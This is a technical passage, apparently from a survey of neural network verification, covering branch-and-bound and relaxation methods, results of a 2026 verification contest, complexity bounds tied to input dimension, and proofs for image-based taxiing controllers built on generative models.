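A solver first lets d take any value from 0 to 1. Eliminating d from the constraints leaves the triangle, so this step gives −0.1 again. The solver finds this value at (0.55, 0.05) with d = 0.5, which represents a half-on neuron that doesn't exist in the real network. Running the network at (0.55, 0.05) gives f = 0.1, so this input isn't a counterexample. The solver then has to try d = 1 and d = 0 separately.

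Branch and bound applies this idea without necessarily using a general-purpose solver. It bounds the whole problem with a cheap relaxation, and if the bound doesn't settle the question, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. At r = 0.45, we can split on the second neuron:

- If z₂ ≥ 0, then f = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
- If z₂ ≤ 0, then f = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6 in the ball.

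Both bounds are positive, which proves the claim. At r = 0.5, the first case has a minimum of 0 at actual inputs such as (1, 0), so the same procedure finds a counterexample. The method is complete for ReLU networks because repeated splitting eventually fixes every unstable neuron, and each remaining case is then a linear program. In the worst case it has to examine 2ᵏ cases, but one good bound can settle many of them together.

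The bound of 0.6 comes from the point (0.55, 0.05), which doesn't satisfy z₂ ≤ 0. We can use that condition to improve the bound. Since x₁ + x₂ = 2x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) and the condition makes the last term at least 0, f is at least 2 × 0.55 = 1.1. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses its β parameters to build conditions of this kind into its backward bounds.

*Clip-and-Verify* also uses the conditions to shrink the input box. Here x₂ ≥ x₁ ≥ 0.55, so the range of x₂ shrinks from [0.05, 0.95] to [0.55, 0.95]. A smaller box gives tighter ranges for the other neurons and may make more of them stable. The method's developers report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that this more than halved both the problem size and the running time on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

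A verifier can also split the input region. Suppose we cut the ball of radius 0.45 at x₂ = 0.5. In the lower half, z₂ is at least 0.05, so the second neuron is now stable and f = 2x₂ ≥ 0.1. In the upper half, z₁ is at least 1.05 and z₂ is at most 0.95, so even interval arithmetic proves that f is at least 0.1. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits inputs for smaller networks and problems, and splits neurons for larger ReLU networks.

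### What interval and triangle bounds cannot prove

One might hope to avoid splitting by choosing a network that computes the same function but is easier to bound. This sometimes works. The clause-counting network computes the value of a logical variable as 2·max(0, z − ½) − 2·max(0, z − 1), for which interval arithmetic gives useless bounds unless z has tight limits. A construction by Baader and colleagues computes the same function as

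1 − max(0, 1 − 2·max(0, z − ½)).

Interval arithmetic finds the exact output range, 0 to 1, even if the input z can be any real number, because one ReLU cuts off values below 0 and the other cuts off values above 1. A network with exact interval bounds exists for every function of one variable that consists of finitely many straight pieces and never switches between rising and falling.

Interval arithmetic has trouble with functions that rise and then fall, as the three-point theorem of Mirman and colleagues shows. The points are −2, 0 and 2 with alternating labels, and the specification requires robustness all the way to the midpoints at −1 and 1, so the network's output must be 0 at both. The proof shows that whenever a network gives the same output at two points, the interval bounds for some smaller interval strictly between them still include that output. Interval arithmetic therefore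 cannot exclude 0 on the smaller interval, even though the network is correct throughout it.

This limit concerns exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates the function as closely as desired and has interval bounds equally close to the function's true range on every box. With the right network, interval bounds can therefore prove a specification that leaves some room before the decision boundary. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will be small or that training will find it.

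The triangle relaxation handles more functions of one variable, but it has its own limit when there are two inputs:

| Method | Every one-input function that never changes direction | Every convex one-input function | Every one-input function with finitely many straight pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| CROWN with a fixed lower slope | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
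| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" means that for each such function, some ReLU network computes it, and the method can find that network's exact range on every interval.

The triangle relaxation gives a loose upper bound for a network that computes the larger of two inputs, max(x, y), as y + max(0, x − y). If both inputs run from 0 to 1, then x − y runs from −1 to 1, and the upper edge of the triangle is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2 on the output. This bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the output never exceeds 1.

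Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network avoids the problem. Any network for max(x, y) has finitely many linear regions, so some point on the line x = y has a small neighbourhood in which each ReLU either switches exactly on that line or doesn't switch. In that neighbourhood, they can replace the network with a single ReLU and an affine function without loosening the triangle bounds, and this simpler network fails as above. The exact range is easy to find, since max(x, y) is highest when both inputs are at their upper limits. The triangle relaxation fails because it bounds each ReLU separately, ignoring how its input relates to the other values in the network.

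### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations use constraints that involve several neurons, or several inputs to a layer, at once. In the max(x, y) example, x and y are both at most 1, so max(0, x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding y to both sides gives max(x, y) ≤ 1, which is the exact upper bound. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends this argument to the largest of any number of inputs.

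The same idea proves the claim about f at r = 0.45 without splitting. In that ball, x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0.05, so max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ − 0.05. Subtracting this from x₁ + x₂ gives f ≥ x₂ + 0.05 ≥ 0.1, which is the true minimum.

One might expect that including enough neurons would always give exact bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that it doesn't, even when the relaxation treats each whole layer perfectly. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with two ReLUs:

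u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The next layer uses ReLUs to compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not (1, 1), halfway between them, because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive. The true minimum of the output is 1. Any convex set containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the output is 0. The relaxation passes such a set to the next layer, so its lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output by a large number makes the error in this bound as large as we like.

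Treating several layers together removes the problem only if the relaxation covers the entire network. If it treats any fixed share of the layers below 100 per cent together, Mao and colleagues can add layers that copy their inputs until no group of layers connects the two parts of the example. They have checked all their proofs in Lean.

Splitting the input region into suitable pieces restores exact bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation in the worst case, and can need exponentially fewer. Their comparison may overstate the practical advantage. It requires each piece to have bounds that are guaranteed to be exact, so the single-neuron method must keep splitting until every neuron is stable, whereas a real verifier stops as soon as a bound is good enough to prove the property. Multi-neuron bounds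 also take much longer to compute for each piece. As a compromise, α,β-CROWN adds selected constraints, known as cutting planes, to its fast linear bounds.

### The 2026 verification contest

The annual VNN-COMP contest, which began in 2020, tests these methods on a wide range of networks. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented cloud computers of similar cost, and each team chose between machines with and without a graphics processor. The main track had 3,373 problems, grouped into 24 sets called benchmarks. At least half of the participants had voted for each benchmark. The best tool on a benchmark received 100 points and the others proportionally fewer, so a benchmark with 12 problems counted as much as one with 1,080.

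| Tool | Score (out of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect or missing a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
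| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The leading tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was a new tool that developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It had no incorrect results in the main track.

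The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on each benchmark, ordered from most unsolved problems to fewest. Radii are in the L-infinity norm, and 1/255 is one brightness level.

| Benchmark | Input region | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (small image transformers) | Radius 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | Radius not stated | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA (digits and photographs) | Radius not stated | 25 | 127 | 28 |
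| TinyImageNet (photographs) | Radius not stated | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Radius 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | Radius 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, apparently in brightness levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| YOLO (object detection) | Radius not stated | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| cGAN (image generation) | Small ranges for a distance and four noise values | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | Camera shifts of about 0.01 mm or turns of 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 1 |
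| ml4acopf (power grids) | Changes in electrical load | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| SoundnessBench | Synthetic, some with hidden counterexamples | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | Box around the numerical codes of a sentence's rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | Ranges of database and video-streaming inputs | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Blocks of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | Not stated | 121 | 29 | 0 |
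| ReluSplitter | Same regions as in older benchmarks | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | Each variable from 0 to 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| LSNC (drone stability) | Ring-shaped sets of flight states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Distribution shift (digits) | A range of slanted versions of one digit | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Collins RUL (aircraft parts) | Often 2 to 16 readings changed by 5 to 40% | 45 | 17 | 0 |
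| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | Ranges of position, heading and two image variables | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| TLL (synthetic) | The whole square from −2 to 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Cersyve (controllers) | The whole bounded set of system states | 6 | 6 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved everything in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, and five image benchmarks account for 190 of its 209 unsolved problems. It also solved all 245 problems in the extended track, which contained six less popular benchmarks. In one of these, all 50 claims that an ACAS Xu network is monotone turned out to be false.

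The overall success rate of 94 per cent depends heavily on which problems people submitted. SafeNLP, whose networks have only 128 ReLUs, supplied almost a third of the problems, and without it the rate is 91 per cent. The image benchmarks are harder than a random sample of images would be. ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet exclude images that a basic CROWN-style method could verify. In Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve 18 of the 60 problems within 1,000 seconds.

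On the ViT benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result needs checking because the benchmark's proposers had removed almost every image with a known counterexample, so a verifier that wrongly reported "proved" every time would be unlikely to lose points. ACT was also wrong on seven of the eight false properties in the distribution-shift benchmark.

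Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives an estimate of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, then applies CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without splitting if those bounds are too loose. On MalBeWare it proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so linear bounds were nearly sufficient there. The gap was larger on ACAS Xu (54 against 139) and SafeNLP (161 against 418). SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not explain the whole difference.

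ReluSplitter tests the effect of unstable neurons more directly. It rewrites a network so that some stable neurons become unstable, while the function that the network computes stays the same. In the two-neuron example at r = 0.1, z₁ always lies between 1.3 and 1.7, so we could replace the first ReLU with

1.5 + max(0, z₁ − 1.5) − max(0, 1.5 − z₁).

This expression equals z₁, but both of its ReLUs switch inside the ball, and the triangle bound on f falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The benchmark mixes rewritten networks with their originals. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its problems, while PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

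The first verifications of ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Four tools also solved every problem in SAT ReLU, which encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks. The NP-hardness proofs use the same kind of translation, but formulas of this size are small enough to solve.

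## Fewer free inputs, and when that helps

An input region can be small because each input varies only slightly or because most inputs are fixed. The effective input dimension of a specification is the number of inputs it leaves free to vary. For an L-infinity ball around an MNIST image, it is 784, however small the radius. If only one pixel can vary, it is 1, even if that pixel can take any value from black to white.

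### Small changes and few changes

Suppose a neuron in the first layer has 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05. If every pixel can move by 0.01, the neuron's input can move by 784 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.392 in either direction. If one pixel can move by 0.5 and the others stay fixed, its input can move by only 0.025. The neuron is therefore much more likely to be stable in the second region, even though the one free pixel can move 50 times as far as any pixel in the first.

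The number of free inputs matters even more when a large region has to be covered with smaller regions. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 is a box with sides of 0.2, so five fit along each edge of a unit cube. If the cube has one dimension for each of d free inputs, covering it takes 5ᵈ boxes.

| Free inputs | Boxes of side 0.2 that cover the unit cube |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
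| 30 | about 10²¹ |
| 784 | about 10⁵⁴⁸ |

If each box takes one second to check, the case with five inputs takes 52 minutes. Checking the whole cube one box at a time can prove a limit on an output, but it can't prove that a classifier is robust everywhere, because that claim is false.

Verifiers that split the input region face the same growth. Halving every side of a box produces 32 smaller boxes for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for 784. In practice, verifiers split only some sides and stop wherever the bounds are good enough, but they have far more sides to choose from with hundreds of free inputs.

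### Visiting every linear region

A verifier can also divide the input space along the boundaries where the network's ReLUs switch on or off. Suppose the network has d inputs and l layers, including the output layer, with n ReLUs in each of the l − 1 hidden layers. The ReLUs in the first hidden layer switch along n hyperplanes, which cut the input space into at most about nᵈ pieces, and known algorithms can list these in about as many steps. Within each piece, the inputs to the second layer are affine functions of the network's inputs, so that layer's ReLUs add at most n hyperplanes and cut the piece into at most about nᵈ parts. Repeating this for every hidden layer gives at most about n^((l−1)d) regions, and the verifier solves one linear program in each.

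For fixed l and d, this is a polynomial in n, but the exponent can still be large. With five inputs, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 32 if there is one hidden layer, and by 2³⁰, or about a billion, if there are six.

Froese and colleagues give evidence that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Their evidence rests on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem used in the basic NP-hardness proof. It states that there is a constant c above 0 such that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with v variables in 2^(cv) steps. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm that takes, say, 2^√v steps.

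The basic hardness proof uses one network input per logical variable, so it doesn't apply to networks with few inputs. Froese and colleagues start instead from a graph problem. Each vertex has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether some k vertices, one of each colour, are all joined to one another. Trying every choice of k vertices in a graph with N vertices takes up to Nᵏ steps. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the exponent of N in the running time of any algorithm for this problem must grow in proportion to k.

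They turn each such graph into a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a number of inputs proportional to k. The network has a positive output for some input exactly when the k vertices exist. A verifier whose exponent grew more slowly than the number of inputs would therefore solve the graph problem too quickly. They similarly prove that if the number of inputs is fixed, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of layers.

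These results don't settle the constant that multiplies d in the exponent. A method that took n^(d/10) steps instead of nᵈ would be consistent with them and very useful. But they make it unlikely that any algorithm's running time is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size, n. Such an algorithm does exist for a different question, whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two inputs the same output. Its running time is (d + 1)ᵈ multiplied by a fixed power of n, and the first factor is only 7,776 for five inputs. Froese and colleagues show that there is probably no such algorithm for this question when the network has more hidden layers.

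Approximating a network's highest output to within any constant factor is as hard as finding it exactly, because even a poor approximation would show whether the maximum is zero or positive.

### Hard networks with one input

Depth can make verification hard even when only one input varies and each layer has at most four ReLUs. Bournez and colleagues proved this in October 2026 by encoding a list of true and false values as a single number between 0 and 1.

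The number is written in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. If p is true, q is false and r is true, the digits are 1, 3 and 1, and the input is 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. A first digit of 1 puts x between ¼ and ½, while a first digit of 3 puts it at ¾ or above. The gap between ½ and ¾ gives a continuous function room to rise from 0 to 1, for example

g(x) = 4·max(0, x − ½) − 4·max(0, x − ¾).

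Ordinary binary digits leave no such gap. The first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and a ReLU network can't reproduce that jump because its output is continuous. With the gapped encoding, the network can read a digit, remove it by replacing x with 4x − 1 − 2g(x), and then read the next digit in the same way.

| Variable | x | g(x) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 29/64 | 0 | true |
| q | 52/64 | 1 | false |
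| r | 16/64 | 0 | true |

A verifier still considers every x from 0 to 1, including values that don't encode anything. At x = 0.6, g is 0.4, which is neither true nor false. Bournez and colleagues address this with a block two ReLUs wide. Repeated n times, the block outputs zero only very close to the 2ⁿ legal codes for n variables. The network carries this output along as an error value while it evaluates the clauses, so an illegal input cannot pass as a solution.

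Networks with one ReLU per layer are the easy case because they compute functions that have few linear pieces and never switch between increasing and decreasing. The cases of two and three ReLUs per layer are open.

For 100 variables, the construction needs inputs precise enough to distinguish neighbouring codes that can be as little as 10⁻⁶⁰ apart. An ordinary 32-bit input has at most about 4.3 billion possible values, so running the network on all of them is enough to check the property. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient method for exact real inputs, but it doesn't show that a small program with one 32-bit input is hard to check.

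A controller applies the same network again and again, which has much the same effect as adding layers. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) construct networks that imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each network maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four new ones, with at most four ReLUs per layer. Two of the numbers hold the machine's memory and current state, one holds intermediate results, and one records whether the starting point was a valid encoding.

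The verification problem is whether any starting point in one box can reach another box within T steps. It is NP-complete if running time is measured against T. If running time is measured against the number of digits in T, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case.

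The worst-case results fit together as follows:

| What is limited | Worst case for ReLU networks |
|---|---|
| Number of inputs and number of layers | Polynomial, with an exponent of about (l − 1)d |
| Number of inputs only | NP-complete, even for one input |
| Number of layers only | NP-complete, even for one hidden layer |
| Number of inputs and ReLUs per layer | NP-complete, even for one input and four ReLUs per layer |
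| Total number of ReLUs | Polynomial |

Having few inputs therefore guarantees an efficient method only if the network also has few layers, and even then the exponent may be too large for practical use.

### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, about 13,000 parameters and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The bound on their number of regions is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, which is far too many to visit. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for randomly initialised networks is much lower, about 20 billion regions per unit of volume if the constant in their formula is 1.

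Verifiers have become much faster on these networks since Katz and colleagues first analysed them:

| Property | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 if the intruder is distant and slow | Proved for 41 networks in 394,517 seconds altogether, unfinished for four | PyRAT proved it for all 45 networks, in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each |
| One network advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | Proved in 180,288 seconds, or about 50 hours | Vibecheck proved it in 8.4 seconds |
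| One network never advises a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | Unfinished | α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds |

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN needed at most about 13 seconds for any of the contest's 186 ACAS Xu problems, compared with about 18 for Vibecheck and 25 for PyRAT. Better hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since all three tools used a graphics processor. However, nnenum ran without one and still settled 183 of the problems, with one wrong answer.

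Some questions about these networks are hard even with only five inputs. TwoSafe could not decide the global robustness claim about one of the networks in two hours. That claim compares two runs, so the verifier had to handle ten input numbers and 600 ReLUs.

### Large networks with few free inputs

In the contest's other benchmarks, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The table gives Ladner and colleagues' figures for each benchmark, with α,β-CROWN's results.

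| Benchmark | Parameters | Effective input dimension | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLL | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| LSNC | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| SafeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
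| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| MalBeWare | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

α,β-CROWN settled 390 of 391 problems in the six benchmarks with at most six free inputs. It settled only 62 per cent of the ViT problems, although the ViT networks are much smaller than most of the cGAN and TLL networks.

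Other differences between the benchmarks affect these results. The three photograph benchmarks (ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) leave out the easiest images, and ViT contains nonlinear steps that are harder to bound than ReLUs. TLL's parameter counts are misleading because most of the weights in its largest networks are zero. MalBeWare shows that having many free inputs doesn't always make a problem hard.

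The number of free inputs can also depend on how someone writes the specification. In MetaRoom, a camera shifts or turns slightly, so a single number determines the whole image. But the benchmark lets each of the 5,376 pixel values vary independently within its own range. This box contains every image the moving camera can produce, along with a vast number that it can't. The cGAN networks have only five free inputs because they include an image generator that turns five numbers into a picture.

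VGG-16 classifies colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, each represented by 150,528 numbers. Some of its contest properties allow only one of these numbers to change. The first layer applies 64 filters, each covering a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so one changed number can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. The others keep the same value, so they are stable. The affected patch grows from layer to layer, but much of the early computation remains fixed.

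Vibecheck proved 16 of the 18 properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per property. Some of the properties let all 150,528 numbers vary, and α,β-CROWN proved those too. Ladner and colleagues don't state how large the changes are, so we can't use these results to separate the effect of the number of free inputs from that of the radius.

### From samples to proofs

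With few free inputs, sample points can lie close together throughout the region. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, correctly answered all 92 problems in TLL and LinearizeNN. On cGAN, which has five free inputs, it got two of its 21 answers wrong.

Sampling can prove a property if we also know how much the output can change between samples. In the small classifier with two inputs and two ReLUs, an L-infinity change of r moves the margin by at most 4r. The square where x₁ runs from 0 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.7 can be divided into 36 smaller squares with sides of 0.1. Every point is within 0.05 of the centre of a small square, so its margin is within 0.2 of the margin at that centre. The lowest margin at the 36 centres is 0.3, at (0.55, 0.65), so the margin is at least 0.1 throughout the large square. Running the network 36 times therefore proves that the classifier predicts class 0 everywhere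 in it. With 784 inputs, the same grid would require 6⁷⁸⁴ runs.

If the set of permitted inputs is finite, we can run the classifier on every input, which either finds a counterexample or proves the property without a bound on the rate of change. This method is sound and complete for any model, and it checks the program that people will run, including its rounding errors. For example, a model with 20 yes-or-no features has only 1,048,576 possible inputs.

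The contest's one-number properties for VGG-16 fix in advance which number may change. Exhaustive checking can also prove a property that lets an attacker choose any one of the 150,528 numbers and set it to any of its 255 other levels. This allows about 38.4 million altered images, which take less than 11 hours to check at 1,000 images per second. If the attacker can change two numbers, there are about 7 × 10¹⁴ altered images, and checking them at the same speed would take more than 23,000 years.

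### Shorter proofs for small transformers

Sometimes understanding how a model works can replace most of an exhaustive check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest number in a short list. They compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy, the share of all possible lists it answers correctly.

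With 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million lists of length four, so a computer can check every one and find the exact accuracy. There are more than 10¹⁸ lists of length ten, which is too many to check. These transformers work by giving more weight to larger numbers, so a shorter proof can group together all lists with the same largest number and the same last number, then check only the worst ways of filling the other places. The number of cases then grows roughly with the cube of how many numbers are possible (here, 64), whatever the length of the list.

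Grouping cases makes the proof shorter, but the bound has to hold for the worst list in each group and allow for combinations of errors that may never occur together. For example, suppose a model picks the larger of two numbers from 0 to 63. Its margin for the correct answer is twice their difference, plus an irregular error that depends on both numbers.

| What the proof uses | Pairs it guarantees | Guaranteed accuracy |
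|---|---|---|
| The exact error for each of the 4,096 pairs, assuming the model is always right | All | 100% |
| The error is never larger than 3 | Equal numbers, or a difference of at least 2 | 96.9% |
| The error is never larger than 9 | Equal numbers, or a difference of at least 5 | 88.0% |

The model is the same in all three rows. Using a single limit on the error avoids checking each pair, but it can't guarantee the answer for pairs where an error of that size could change it. A quicker calculation may also give a looser limit, such as 9 instead of 3, which guarantees less.

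Gross and colleagues found the same pattern in their transformers: shorter proofs generally guaranteed less accuracy. Proofs based on a more faithful account of how the model works gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that fits no simple pattern. Its effect on any one step may be small, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case at every step, and these errors compound through the model.

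## Describing the inputs a system will meet

A collision-avoidance network takes five numbers with known physical ranges as input, so an engineer can specify its input region in a few lines. A camera delivers thousands of numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a runway. Yet those combinations are the legal inputs that Goodfellow and Papernot want defined before verification begins, and they often far outnumber the examples in a test set.

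Researchers mostly avoid the problem by proving robustness in small balls around test images. Goodfellow and Papernot object that we can't list all the points that need a ball, because we can't imagine every input that will occur naturally in future. They also object that the ball's size and shape are somewhat arbitrary and may not match the region where the class should stay the same.

A small L-infinity ball around an image of a handwritten digit is a poor match for the inputs a system will meet. Moving the digit one pixel to the left can turn pixels at its edge from black to white, which puts the new image at an L-infinity distance of almost 1 from the original, far outside a ball of radius 0.1. The ball also contains a vast number of speckled versions of the digit that a scanner is unlikely to produce.

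### Alternatives to the ball

| Input region | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball around an example | Every small change, including an attacker's | Larger harmless changes, and inputs far from every example |
| Ranges of named sensor variables | Every combination of readings within the ranges | Readings outside the ranges |
| Brightness changes or rotations of an example | Large changes of the chosen kind | Other kinds of change, and other scenes |
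| Images that a generative model can produce | New scenes, with no list of examples | Real images that the model can't produce |

Ranges of sensor variables are the easiest to justify, because each limit has a physical meaning. They usually include some combinations of values that can't occur. This can make a true property harder to prove, or add counterexamples that don't matter in practice, but it never makes a proof unsound.

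Brightness is nearly as simple. Brightening an image evenly adds the same number b to every pixel, so a verifier can treat b as the only input and add an affine layer that turns b into an image. The earlier linear classifier had 784 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and its L-infinity radius at one image was about 0.064. If half its weights are positive and half negative, brightening the image evenly doesn't change the score until some pixels reach their upper limit. ReLUs can describe that limit too, since min(1, v) = 1 − max(0, 1 − v).

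Rotations are harder because each pixel of the rotated image depends nonlinearly on the angle. One solution is to give every pixel its own range and verify the resulting box, as in the MetaRoom benchmark, but the bounds are loose unless the range of angles is small. A set of rotations also starts from one particular picture, so Goodfellow and Papernot's first complaint still applies.

### A generator in place of the camera

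Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, address both complaints by training a second network to produce the images. (This is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz led the 2017 work on ACAS Xu.) Their controller steers a small aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing supplies an image, which software reduces to 8 × 16 grey pixels. From these 128 numbers, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, in metres, and its heading error, θ, in degrees. The steering angle is then

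φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

If the aircraft is 5 metres from the centre line and points 10° further outwards, a correct estimate gives a steering angle of about −8°, which turns the aircraft back by about 8° per second.

The image generator comes from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, one network learns to produce images that a second network, trained at the same time, can't easily tell from real ones. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 flight-simulator images taken along one 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, extra numbers that account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ. The latent variables were meant to capture effects of the aircraft's position along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

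Feeding the generator's output into the controller makes one network with four inputs instead of 128. Most verifiers could not handle the original generator's architecture, so the researchers trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to imitate it. The proof then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the possible states, with p from −11 to 11 metres and θ from −30° to 30°, into 128 × 128 cells.
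2. For each cell, find the lowest and highest steering angles over all its states and all latent values, using zonotope bounds and splitting.
3. Use these two angles and the equations of motion to compute a box that contains every possible next state, and record which cells the box touches.
4. Follow these links from cell to cell to find everywhere the aircraft could go.

The runway's edges are 10 metres from its centre line. The proof guarantees that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it. The proof is inconclusive for some cells near an edge where the aircraft points outwards, probably because there is too little time to turn. A second result is that from any position on the runway and any heading error up to 10°, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

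Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reran the method from the same starting states and reported 22 seconds. With tighter bounds, they shrank the final region from 661 cells to 240, but it took 26 seconds to settle.

### Judging the generator

These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they guarantee nothing about real images it can't produce. If the generator also produces unrealistic images, the property becomes harder to prove, but a successful proof still holds. Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Katz, Corso and colleagues found strange artefacts at extreme latent values, so they cut the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8, which could have removed realistic images as well.

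To look for missing images, they took each training image and searched for the closest image the generator could produce at the same p and θ. This search is an optimization problem for a verifier. They measured closeness with the L2 norm, under which changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The generator's recall is the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance. Cutting the latent range did not reduce recall significantly. Recall also exposed the weakness of an alternative generator, which drew only the stretches of runway between the dashes.

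Recall was measured on 10,000 simulated images of one runway, so a high value isn't evidence about rain, dusk or another airport. High recall also doesn't limit how differently the controller might react to a real image and the generated image nearest to it. Proving the property for every image within some distance of a generated one could address this second gap. Katz, Corso and colleagues leave combining the generator with such distance bounds to future work.

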